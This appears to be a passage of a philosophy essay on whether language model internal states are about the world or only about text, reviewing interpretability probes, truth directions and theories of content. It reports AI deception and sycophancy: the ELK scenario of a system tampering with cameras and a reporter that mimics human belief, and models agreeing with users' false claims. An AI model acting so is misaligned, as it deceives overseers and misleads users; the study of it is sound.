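*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) studies how models recall capital cities, using mainly GPT2-Medium, a small model with 24 layers. Each layer adds vectors to a running state, and the model converts the final state into a prediction. Researchers can also convert the state after an earlier layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there.

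The model received one worked example, about France and Paris, and was then asked for the capital of Poland. In the middle layers, the most probable next word was "Poland". At layer 19, it switched abruptly to "Warsaw" because of a vector that this layer added.

The researchers saved that vector and then gave the model a nonsense prompt that repeats the words "table mug free China". The prompt has nothing to do with capitals, and the model would normally continue the pattern with "China". When they replaced part of the calculation in the last few layers with the saved vector, the model predicted "Beijing".

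The vector didn't always work this well. Across 248 countries and territories, the right capital rose on average from roughly the tenth most probable word to the third. It became the most probable word in only 21.3% of cases, and in about 37% the vector had no real effect. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had only weak associations between some countries and their capitals, especially for rarely mentioned countries. Sometimes the model gave the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. On a larger model, GPT-J, the effect was positive but very weak.

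Still, a vector taken from a question about Poland often moved the model towards the capitals of other countries, so it can't simply encode the word "Warsaw". Williams treats this as some evidence that a model's processing is sensitive to relations between its states. He speculates that the model might work out the step from France to Paris and then take the same step from Poland. The experiment shows that adding the vector affects the model's answers, but not that the model compares its states for France and Paris.

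Models have components that could make such a comparison. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different tokens, can exploit relations between states. They multiply pairs of vectors to get a number that depends on how the vectors are related. Whether a model uses this ability is a separate question for each relation, such as capitals or distances between cities.

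Merullo and colleagues also found vectors that put verbs into the past tense and capitalized words. The capitalization vector was the most reliable. It made the right word the most probable one in 53.5% of cases and failed to have a real effect in only about 4%. Turning "brown" into "Brown" changes only the spelling, so a model's use of vector addition is not evidence for or against the states involved having world content.

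*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) separates spelling from meaning more carefully. A model's state for "boat" encodes what boats are, but also that the word starts with "b" and looks like "coat". In the study, arithmetic on meanings worked only within the part of the activation space that carries meaning, and a different part worked better for tasks such as finding a word's first letter. This helps rule out spelling as the explanation for a result about capital cities, but the part that carries meaning could still reflect which words people use together.

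### Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

Gurnee and Tegmark showed that a probe can read latitude and longitude from a model's activations. Chen, Gan and colleagues (*More than Correlation*, 2023) then tested whether changing that information changes what a model writes about cities.

They trained probes to predict cities' coordinates from the activations of GPT-Neo, another fairly small language model. They then gave the model sentences that began with a city's name and continued "is located in the country of". At the twelfth layer, they changed the activation for the last token of the name in 80 small steps. Each step moved the probe's prediction closer to the city's true coordinates in one version and further away in the other. They put the changed activation back and recorded which country the model named.

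| Change to the activation | How often the right country was the top answer | How often it was in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the true coordinates | Up 0.18 percentage points | Up 0.35 percentage points |
| Away from the true coordinates | Down 49.6 percentage points | Down 69.8 percentage points |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the improvement was tiny because the model was already doing nearly as well as it could. They take the collapse as evidence that the model uses spatial information.

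The collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model would probably do badly after such a large change whether or not it used coordinates. Moving an activation away from a city's coordinates, unlike moving it towards them, has no natural stopping point, so 80 steps might produce an activation unlike anything the model normally handles. On Harding's criteria, the output should also get worse in the expected way, so that if someone moves Paris east, for instance, the model starts to name countries further east. The published measurements cover how far the right country fell but not which words replaced it.

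Chen and colleagues ran a related test on a classifier, a separate program they had trained to name a city's country from the model's final layer. Random changes to the activations did not change the classifier's accuracy, so damage is a less likely explanation for the classifier's results. They don't report the same comparison for the model's own next-word predictions.

They also moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell, although the changes were too small to alter its final answer. This result is more persuasive than the collapse because the scores moved in the direction expected from geography. It shows that a change in the encoded location carries through to the end of the network. But the researchers had added the classifier, so the result doesn't show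 that the model uses the location to choose its next word.

### Canberra or Sydney?

Williams sets two conditions for exploiting a correspondence. The first, *causal sensitivity*, requires later processing to respond to the relations among a model's states. The second, *success relevance*, requires the model's success to depend on how well those relations match a particular thing.

Evidence of causal sensitivity does not always settle success relevance. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model then steered every conversation to the bridge and even named it as the most calorific food at McDonald's. This shows that the feature affects the output, but not whether it normally helps the model because it matches the bridge or because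 it matches writing about the bridge.

Williams proposes testing for success relevance by changing the model's states in two ways. One change makes the relations among the states fit the relation in the world more closely, and the other makes them fit the word statistics more closely. The change that improves performance more indicates which correspondence the model exploits. This test requires cases where the relation in the world and the word statistics differ, so he suggests countries like Australia, where people probably mention Sydney more often than the capital, Canberra, and Nigeria, where they probably mention Lagos more often than the capital, Abuja.

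In an example with invented numbers, a model that has learned only to predict text completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40%. An experimenter changes the model's states so that its state for Australia is related to its state for Canberra as its state for France is to its state for Paris. This raises Canberra to 85%. She then starts again from the original model and creates the same relation between the states for Australia and Sydney, which raises Sydney to 70%.

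We can score each version by its average loss, as in training, where lower is better. The result depends on what people write.

| Change to the model's states | Canberra | Sydney | Loss if 90% of writers put Canberra | Loss if only 30% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| To fit the capital | 85% | 15% | 0.34 | 1.38 |
| To fit the most-mentioned city | 30% | 70% | 1.12 | 0.61 |

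The change towards Canberra helps the model predict what writers will put if most of them know the capital, but the change towards Sydney helps more if most get it wrong. On Williams's view, the change towards Canberra improves a model that developers have fine-tuned to give accurate answers, even if most writers put Sydney.

One sentence is not enough to test a model, however. If the change towards Canberra also improved predictions about where ambassadors live and where parliament passes laws, even though most writers called Sydney the capital, this would suggest that matching the real capital helps the model predict text. The experimenter would need to choose the sentences before seeing any results, because otherwise she could favour Sydney by adding sentences about the opera house.

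The two changes must also be comparable. The same activation may carry information about Australia's animals and its spelling conventions, and damaging that information would make the model worse for irrelevant reasons. To guard against this, the experimenter could use Harding's controls, checking that probes for other properties still give the same results and comparing each change with random changes of the same size.

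Williams points out that Chen and colleagues' experiment falls short of this test in two ways. They varied only how well the model's states matched real coordinates, not how well they matched a rival such as the statistics of place names. Moving Tokyo's activation towards Buenos Aires probably also moves it closer to the words people use around "Buenos Aires", so either correspondence could explain the rise in Argentina's score. Their data included London, Ontario, which is in Canada but has a name usually associated with the UK. Cities like this would be useful for comparing the two explanations.

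They also scored the model on whether it named the true country, although GPT-Neo had learned only to predict text. By Williams's standard, they should have asked whether its answers became more probable as continuations. The choice of standard makes little difference for most cities, because people usually write the right country, but it matters in the cases that could separate the two hypotheses.

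### How much a positive result would establish

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to separating capitals from famous cities. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", and when they used features for British Columbia, it answered "Victoria".

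People write much more about Los Angeles and Vancouver than about Sacramento and Victoria, so the model was not simply naming each place's most famous city. But the sentence contained the word "capital", and people who write about the capital of British Columbia usually name Victoria, so a model that had learned only which city tends to appear with both "capital" and "British Columbia" could have given the same answer. The researchers also swapped one place for another, whereas Williams's test would vary how well the model's states fit each of two competing relations.

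If the model did better in the full test when its states fitted the real capitals, this would be good evidence that it does not rely on how often people mention cities with countries. On a theory like Shea's, it would also support the claim that the states represent capitals. But it would rule out only the rival correspondence that the experimenter had included. A defender of text content could propose a better one, the relation between a country and the city that writers *call* its capital. For nearly every country, that relation picks out the real capital.

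These two relations could differ only where mistakes are widespread, and even then the model would not necessarily learn the truth. Beckmann and Queloz observe that a model learns to distinguish two things only if doing so helps it predict the next token. If every text called Sydney the capital of Australia and nothing else hinted at Canberra, learning the real capital would not help the model predict text. The most informative cases are therefore those where the training data also includes evidence against a common mistake, such as the islanders' record of who recovered after drinking coconut milk, which contradicted the common saying.

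For a teleosemantic theory, how the state came about also matters. An intervention on a finished model shows what helps it now, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière require training to have selected the state *because* it carried information about the world. Researchers could look for this by repeating the test on copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The case for such selection would be much stronger if the states came to fit the real capitals only once that fit had begun to improve the model's performance.

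## Do models keep apart what is true and what people say?

Most atlases give Canberra as the capital of Australia, so a model that follows written opinion will usually get it right. Opinion is less reliable on folk remedies and other subjects people often get wrong. Someone who asks a model whether coconut milk cures fever wants to know whether it actually does. If the model's states track only what people believe, it will give the wrong answer when they are wrong. The difference between world content and text content matters most to users in such cases.

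A mistaken answer doesn't show by itself that the model's states are about opinion, because an islander who believes the saying is also mistaken, and that belief is still about milk. Better evidence would be a state that matches the facts where a common belief is wrong, or the absence of any such state even where the training text contains good evidence against the belief.

### The diamond in the vault

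*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a version of this problem. In its thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond. The system's predictor receives camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the resulting footage, the predictor has to take the tampering into account somehow, although a person watching the footage would see nothing wrong.

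An obvious remedy is to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the training answers for simple scenes they fully understand, so two very different reporters could learn these answers perfectly. A *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor has inferred about the vault. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only for scenes that would fool people, and the training data contains no such scenes.

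Since both reporters have the same loss, nobody can predict which one training will produce. If the people who supply the answers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which copies the mistakes, much as raters who share a misconception reward a model for sharing it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers one proposed fix, rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could get around this by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would think possible.

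This story assumes that the predictor has a state about the diamond, and the problem is how to get an honest report of it. We can't assume that a text-trained model has a comparable state, because human beliefs shaped the predictor itself and not just the reporter. But if researchers find a state that seems to mark statements as true, they can still ask whether it behaves like a direct translator or a human simulator.

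### Searching without an answer key

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for such a state without using any human answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe reads the model's activations for each statement and outputs a probability that it is true, p⁺ for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

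[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The second term stops the probe from giving both statements 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.99 and 0.01 give almost zero. The loss can be calculated without knowing which statement is true.

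The researchers tested the method on ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The probes were right 71.2% of the time on average across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Probes trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%.

They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the model's internal states still separated right answers from wrong ones even when its output imitated the errors in the prompt. This counts against the view that a model's states track only what is likely to come next. But the wrong answers in the prompt weren't popular misconceptions, so a state that tracked what most people would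 answer could also explain the result.

### What Alice thinks

Burns and colleagues assumed that few things besides truth would satisfy their formula. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that *any* yes/no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. For example, a probe that tracks only what the islanders believe gives "yes" 0.99 and "no" 0.01 for the question of whether coconut milk cures fever. Its loss is as low as if it had given the correct answer.

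More demanding consistency tests wouldn't solve the problem, because the laws of probability hold for "true and commonly believed" just as they do for "true". For example, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals 1.

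Farquhar and colleagues then showed that probes pick up the wrong property in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, and many of the probes learned to detect which word was there rather than whether the review was positive. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, and the probes detected that opinion.

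In another version of the experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text in question. Its examples showed her sorting texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave the answer Alice would have given about companies, and they did well on other topics.

These probes look a lot like human simulators, though Farquhar and colleagues warn that simpler explanations exist. For instance, when the prompt stated Alice's opinion, a probe could have succeeded by checking whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared in two places.

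The results are bad news for the method, but they don't count against world content. When the researchers plotted the activations, the points formed groups according to Alice's opinion, and within each group they also divided according to the review. The model had registered both, and Alice's opinion was simply more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be common, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict what they write. (What a reviewer felt about a film is also an odd example of a fact about the world, since it is itself an opinion in a text.)

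According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the method first removes the most noticeable difference between the paired statements, which is that one ends in "yes" and the other in "no". It then assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the next most noticeable difference is that one is true and the other false.

### The trouble with "not"

Other researchers train their probes on statements that people have labelled as true or false. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported good results with this in 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated it on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got an accuracy of 81% to 83% on scientific facts. When they negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. When the training data included both the original scientific facts and negated statements about companies, accuracy rose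 only to between 53% and 60%.

A probe that detected truth would not fail so easily on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann list many properties that the probe might be detecting instead, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". More careful data can rule out some of these, but people can only label statements whose truth they can settle, and informed opinion about those statements nearly always matches the facts. Where a label is wrong because everybody makes the same mistake, a probe that detects common belief will score better than one that detects truth.

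Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built datasets of simple statements to rule out some of these rivals. The statements placed cities in countries, compared numbers or translated Spanish words, and some datasets contained negated versions. They could test, for example, whether the model's state tracks how likely the wording is. The largest LLaMA-2 model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country after the words "The city of Paris is not in", although "France" makes the sentence false.

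| Statement | True? | Commonly believed? | Likely wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | No | No | Yes |
| Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. | No | Yes | Yes |

Truth and likelihood had a correlation of −0.89 for negated translations. Probes trained to distinguish likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets like this. Probes for truth did much better across subjects. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified Spanish translations as true or false more than 95% of the time.

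*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether the wording of the statements could explain that transfer. A classifier given only the words scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while the published probes scored 0.97, so the probes are unlikely to rely on wording. How often people assert each sentence can't easily explain the result either, since hardly anyone has written, for example, that sixty-one is larger than seventy-four.

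The same check shows why one dataset is not enough. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements scored 0.07 on "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model. It had probably learned to detect whether the first number was bigger, which makes "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the score was 0.55.

Marks and Tegmark also intervened on the models. In one of their best results, they took a direction from statements about cities and added it to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations for false Spanish translations. This moved the model's verdict 85% of the way to its usual verdict on true ones. A direction taken from likely and unlikely text moved it 70% of the way. Truth and likelihood are closely correlated for these translations (0.95 in the largest model), so the intervention doesn't show which of the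 two the model was using.

Their work makes it hard to argue that these states track only likely wording. But they acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief, because they deliberately used uncontroversial statements. In their main datasets, they included many sentences like those about Paris and avoided sentences like the one about knuckles, where truth and common belief differ.

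### Truth directions in 2025 and 2026

Later research has mostly found that truth directions are real but less general than they first seemed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four fairly small models. In their main model, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, it classified almost all negated statements incorrectly, but this problem disappeared in the middle layers. Some earlier conclusions therefore depended on which layer the researchers happened to choose.

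Poulis and colleagues also found that the directions became unreliable when a judgement took several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany. Telling the model to assess whether a statement was correct changed the directions too and could make a probe work on a wider range of factual statements.

According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models, and the probes may measure something other than truth. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing methods rest on flawed assumptions. They use a probe with more than two categories, so that not every statement has to be classified as "true" or "false".

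*Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction on the model Qwen3-32B, where it perfectly separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated. The researchers then applied the same direction to copies of the model that further training had steered towards different sets of claims, to measure how strongly each copy marked its own set as true. This kind of experiment can show how a truth direction responds when the training text changes but the world doesn't. If the direction followed the text, that wouldn't settle what it represents, because people who read false reports also change their minds about the world.

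Even if truth probes failed completely, that would not show that a model lacked content about the world, because representing truth in general is more sophisticated than representing particular things. A frog's state can be about flies even though nothing in the frog marks statements as true. Likewise, a model could have one state for where the coconuts are and another for where Boston is without having any general state for truth.

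### How prediction could favour truth

Goldstein and Levinstein note that pre-training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose a source of indirect pressure. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones, so a model can predict text better if it registers whether the text so far has been true. They built a very small model that first memorised individual facts and only later began to separate true statements from false ones, which lowered its prediction loss. Experiments on ordinary pre-trained models supported the same pattern.

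To see how much this could help, suppose that half of letter writers are careful and get 90% of their statements right, and the other half are careless and get 50% right. If a letter's first statement is true, its author is probably careful, and the next statement has a 76% chance of being true. If the first statement is false, the chance is 57%.

But the model can classify the first statement only by using what it has learned from other text. In effect, it learns to distinguish what careful writers say from what careless writers say. Its state could mark the claim about coconut milk as false if mostly careless writers repeat it, but would probably mark it as true if careful writers repeat it too. This mechanism could therefore separate the facts from popular opinion, but not from an error that the best-informed writers share.

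Tracking a group of writers helps a model predict text because the group's members agree with one another, and they agree largely because they are describing the same world. So even if the state simply tracks such a group, as a defender of text content could say, a teleosemantic theory gives some reason to think the state's function concerns the world. That reason would be stronger if training had checked the statements against the facts.

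### Repeating common mistakes

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested what models *say* about popular misconceptions with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions they released in 2021. The questions cover topics such as superstitions, health myths and conspiracy theories. The best model they tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. This is what one would expect if models learn to imitate text, since a better imitator also reproduces more of its errors. (The test was deliberately hard on these models. More than half of the questions had survived a round in which the authors dropped ones that GPT-3 consistently got right.)

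A model that repeats a myth may still have an internal state that registers the facts. Lin, Hilton and Evans found that answers improved when the prompt described a professor who takes questions literally and avoids common myths. Farquhar and colleagues tried the same text on the model Chinchilla and found that it made probes for the right answer more accurate. This happened even when the prompt left out the professor and kept only his instructions, though the effect was less consistent in the other models they tried. The instructions contain no facts about knuckles or mirrors, so Chinchilla must already have had some information that distinguishes the myths from the right answers. That information might still be about text, such as how people who debunk myths write.

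Training on human feedback seems to bring out the same information. OpenAI reported in 2023 that before this training, GPT-4 did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than its predecessor, but after it, GPT-4 did much better. Raters probably changed which of the available answers the model gave, rather than teaching it most of these facts one by one.

TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Its questions have been public for five years, so newer models may well have been trained on them and their correct answers. In early 2025, researchers showed that simple rules could pick the right option in its multiple-choice version nearly 80% of the time without using the question, and its creators released a revised version. A high score today is therefore weak evidence that a model can distinguish what is true from what people believe when nobody has publicly debunked the misconception.

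### Agreeing with the user

Models also adjust their answers to the person they are talking to. Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) found that AI assistants gave more false answers when the prompt included the biography of a less-educated user. In a study by Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), models rejected obviously false sums when asked about them neutrally, but often accepted them if the user did. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable.

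The models judged the same sums correctly when no user had expressed a view, so these results don't show that they track only opinion. The user's opinion changed how the models used the information they had. The most likely explanation is that the models represent both the sum and the user's opinion, and that training has sometimes rewarded them for following the opinion.

Echoing is therefore a stronger reason to distrust a model's answers than to doubt that its states have world content. The evidence for text content would be stronger if the internal signs of the right answer vanished whenever a user disagreed. The experiment with misleading prompts on UnifiedQA suggests that these signs persist, although its prompts contained wrong answers rather than a user's opinion.

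### Better than any single source

A model that learns to reproduce people's judgements can sometimes do better than those people. Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed this in chess by training a model on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, which is roughly beginner level. When the model nearly always chose the move to which it gave the highest probability, it played at about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most probable move is often one that no single player would have found every time. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't outperform them in the same way, apparently because their games were less varied.

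The improvement is real, because the rules of chess decide who wins, whatever the players believe. But it doesn't show that the model's states are about good moves rather than popular ones. The model could have improved by tracking what most players would do, just as the state followed the majority of three reporters.

Outperforming the *majority* would be better evidence. Suppose that three careless writers, each right 60% of the time, say that coconut milk cures fever, and one careful writer, who is right 90% of the time, says that it doesn't. If they write independently and the claim was as likely to be true as false to begin with, the odds that it is true are

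(0.6 / 0.4)³ × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.375

This gives the claim a probability of 27%. A model would side with the one careful writer if it took reliability into account, and with the other three if it just counted assertions.

Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found that language models can learn to weigh sources in something like this way. They fine-tuned models on made-up definitions, each marked with one of two meaningless strings. Only definitions with the first string agreed with the rest of the training data. When the researchers later trained the models on new definitions, the models made more use of those with the first string, even though nothing else about the definitions showed which ones to trust. If ordinary training has a similar effect, a model's states could come to match what a reliable minority says rather than a popular mistake, but the model would still have to learn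 from text which sources were reliable.

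## Do theories of content made for animals fit these systems?

When a frog snaps at a pellet instead of a fly, it gets no food, and this consequence doesn't depend on what people have written. A language model mostly has to use other texts to learn which texts are reliable. Because of differences like this, some philosophers deny that theories of content developed for animals apply to language models. Others want to revise the theories, and still others think content never needed a special link to the world.

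Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on a theory of this kind themselves, but in 2026 they allowed that the best theory for neural networks may be substantially different. They want that theory to distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how a state can be wrong, identify which internal states carry the content, and help predict what happens when we intervene on those states. These demands are sensible, but they assume that content is worth positing because it helps explain how a system works. The best-known objection to meaning in machines doesn't start from that assumption.

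### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back other shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, or for intentionality, which is the philosophers' term for being about something.

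Some critics suggested connecting the room to the world by putting it inside a robot, so that some of the incoming characters come from a camera and some of the outgoing ones move the robot's arms. Searle replied that the man in the room just gets more characters to shuffle, and has no idea that one of them came from a camera pointed at a coconut. If a direct causal link doesn't help, a link through letters and training data won't either. Wolfgang Stegemann made a similar objection in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post. He wrote that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that a more complicated causal story changes nothing in principle.

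This is a good reply to anyone who thinks causal links produce understanding. But Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some states have content, and the man's ignorance of Chinese is little evidence about whether anything in the room is about coconuts. Searle would answer that without a mind the room has only derived content, as a map does. He later argued that only states that are conscious, or could become so, have underived content. But the story of the room doesn't establish this further claim about consciousness.

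The argument may also rule out meaning in brains. Wojciech Kryszak, who agreed with Stegemann, asked in his comment how the electrical potentials and chemicals in our skulls acquire meaning. No neuron can identify the eye as the source of its input. Searle answered that brains have the right causal powers, as plants do for photosynthesis, but he couldn't say what those powers were. Researchers therefore can't use his view to tell which of a brain's many correlations amount to content. His view could still be true, but we would need a theory of consciousness to apply it.

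### Does something have to matter to the system?

Cojocariu also denies that a causal history is enough, but he starts with animals. A cat stalking a mouse tracks the mouse's position and speed, and the mouse matters to the cat. He calls this connection *basic grounding*. An organism forms it through a series of encounters, from its own place in the world, with things that matter to it. Like the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, he thinks that this connection involves no representational content, and that content arises only when language is added. A child is already connected to cats before she hears the word "cat", and the word attaches to that connection. A model learns how the word relates to other words but, in his view, has no such connection to cats.

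On this view, a model has no content about the world, and adding a camera would not give it any. Cojocariu thinks that training on huge batches of pictures in parallel is nothing like encountering things over a lifetime, and that a system can't master words first and then work back to the experience.

His best argument is that "causal ancestry is not causal coupling." A detector in a frog fires when a fly crosses the frog's field of view and stops when the fly is gone. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's weights, but no fire controls the weights in this way. He imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their language changes with their lives, and "outside" soon comes to suggest a lethal lack of air. The model keeps producing advice to step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on the settlers' new writing.

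The story shows that a model's weights can go out of date. But Cojocariu describes the model as a map of Earth, and a map of Earth is still about Earth when someone carries it to Mars. The story also leaves out the model's activations, which depend on its current input as well as its weights. If software adds a pressure gauge's reading to each prompt, some activations will change with the pressure outside, which is the kind of coupling the frog has. A thermometer has it too, though, and Cojocariu presumably wouldn't say that a thermometer is grounded. His argument therefore depends less on coupling than on the requirement that something matter to the system.

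The requirement explains why a mistake is bad *for* the frog, which may starve. It is harder to see why a mistake is possible only if somebody has something to lose. A person with no interest in astronomy can be wrong about the number of Jupiter's moons. Cojocariu would probably answer that this person learned to use language in a life where mistakes did matter, as when a child learns the word "hot" from a burn. That is true of people, but it doesn't show that content needs such a history.

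Harnad has a weaker requirement for directly grounded words, which need only sensorimotor trial and error, as described in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025). A robot that practised on real objects might eventually meet that requirement, whether or not it cared about them.

Cojocariu also holds that no evaluation in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. This protects his view from contrary evidence but also leaves it without supporting evidence. For example, he reports that models place sentences such as "the dog jumped onto the couch" closer together than general ones such as "dogs are social animals". He takes this as a trace of the writers' experience, but someone who thinks that the model's states are about dogs could expect the same pattern.

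### Beliefs as the best interpretation

Interpretationists think that content doesn't need a special link to the world. Lederman and Mahowald used this view to explain new names. Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, pointed out that the practical way to predict a chess computer's moves is to suppose that it wants to win and knows the rules. He thought that having beliefs is just being reliably predictable in this way.

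A chatbot might tell people where to find coconuts, plan a trip to collect them, and change the plan when it learns of a blight. We would naturally interpret it as having beliefs about coconuts, however indirect its contact with them. These beliefs would not depend on an actual interpreter, just as a vase can be fragile without anyone dropping it. So interpretationism can allow for a kind of underived content.

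A base model is harder to interpret in this way. It will continue a letter by an islander who trusts coconut milk by writing that the milk cures fever, and a doctor's report by writing that it doesn't. An interpreter will predict the model better by supposing that it tracks what each author would write than by crediting it with one fixed belief about the milk. Interpretationism may therefore favour text content for base models and world content for assistants that answer consistently. Goldstein and Levinstein also consider whether models have stable dispositions to act. They find some of the best evidence on this in game-theoretic settings but call the data inconclusive.

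The standard objection to interpretationism comes from Ned Block, who imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length. Its behaviour in conversation would be as easy to interpret as a person's, but most people would deny that it believed anything. Nobody could build such a machine, so an interpretationist may not be very worried. But the example does show a practical weakness in interpretationism, which assigns beliefs to a whole system, so a researcher can't use it to find out which activation carries the belief about milk or to predict what will happen if she changes it.

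### Meaning from use and correction

Another approach explains meaning by the role a sentence plays in people's reasoning. "The capital of France is Paris" lets us infer that Paris is in France, and rules out Lyon as the capital. Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that a model's outputs already play such roles. People rely on and challenge them, and the model adjusts in response. In his view, this makes models participants in linguistic practice, even though they can't take responsibility for what they assert as a person can.

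On this view, the world still constrains the practice. If an islander follows a model's directions and finds no coconuts, she will object, and others will accept her objection. This gives a clear account of how a sentence can be wrong. But Leighton compares a model's outputs to written notes, maps and diagrams, and doesn't claim that their content is underived. A defender of text content could therefore agree with nearly everything he says.

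Leighton also reasonably asks defenders of causal theories, which were designed for perceptions and beliefs, to explain why a causal connection doesn't "wash out" as content passes from perceivers to speakers, then to texts and finally to a trained model. Information can survive these steps, and perhaps a word's reference can too, but neither guarantees that a state in the model has content.

### Content as a gloss

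Frances Egan allows that scientists may talk about content, but denies that content is part of what makes a computational explanation work. In her favourite example, David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage of vision computes a mathematical function that picks out sharp changes in brightness. It would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently and those changes had nothing to do with the edges of objects. For Egan, the function belongs to the theory proper, while calling the mechanism an edge detector is a *gloss* that connects the mathematics to what we wanted to explain, namely how people see objects.

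Applying this to a language model would largely dissolve the dispute. An engineer who wants to know why a model predicts text badly can gloss a state as being about the islanders' sayings, while a doctor who wants to know whether its advice is safe can gloss the same state as being about coconut milk. Neither need be wrong, but they haven't discovered underived content.

Egan's view fits the way researchers often assign labels, but it has the awkward result that whether the state is mistaken about fever depends on who is interpreting it. Egan can reply that glosses aren't arbitrary, since a gloss on which the state was about kettles would explain nothing. Still, a doctor would want to say that the model was already wrong before anyone interpreted the state.

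John Krakauer and William Ramsey question the whole idea of representation on related grounds. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary, they argue that much of the evidence for representations in the brain fits equally well with states that merely mediate between causes and effects. The same is true of the evidence from many experiments on models. If changing an activation changes the model's answer, the activation is a cause of the answer, and we haven't yet gained anything by calling it a representation.

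Content seems useful when we want to explain success. A complete description of the model's arithmetic would be enough to predict the directions it gives an islander, but not to work out whether she will find coconuts or why the directions stop working after a blight. For that, we have to compare something in the model with the beach. This gives us a reason to attribute content about the world when success depends on the world, though Egan could accept this as a good reason for choosing a gloss.

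### Removing the human parts of a theory

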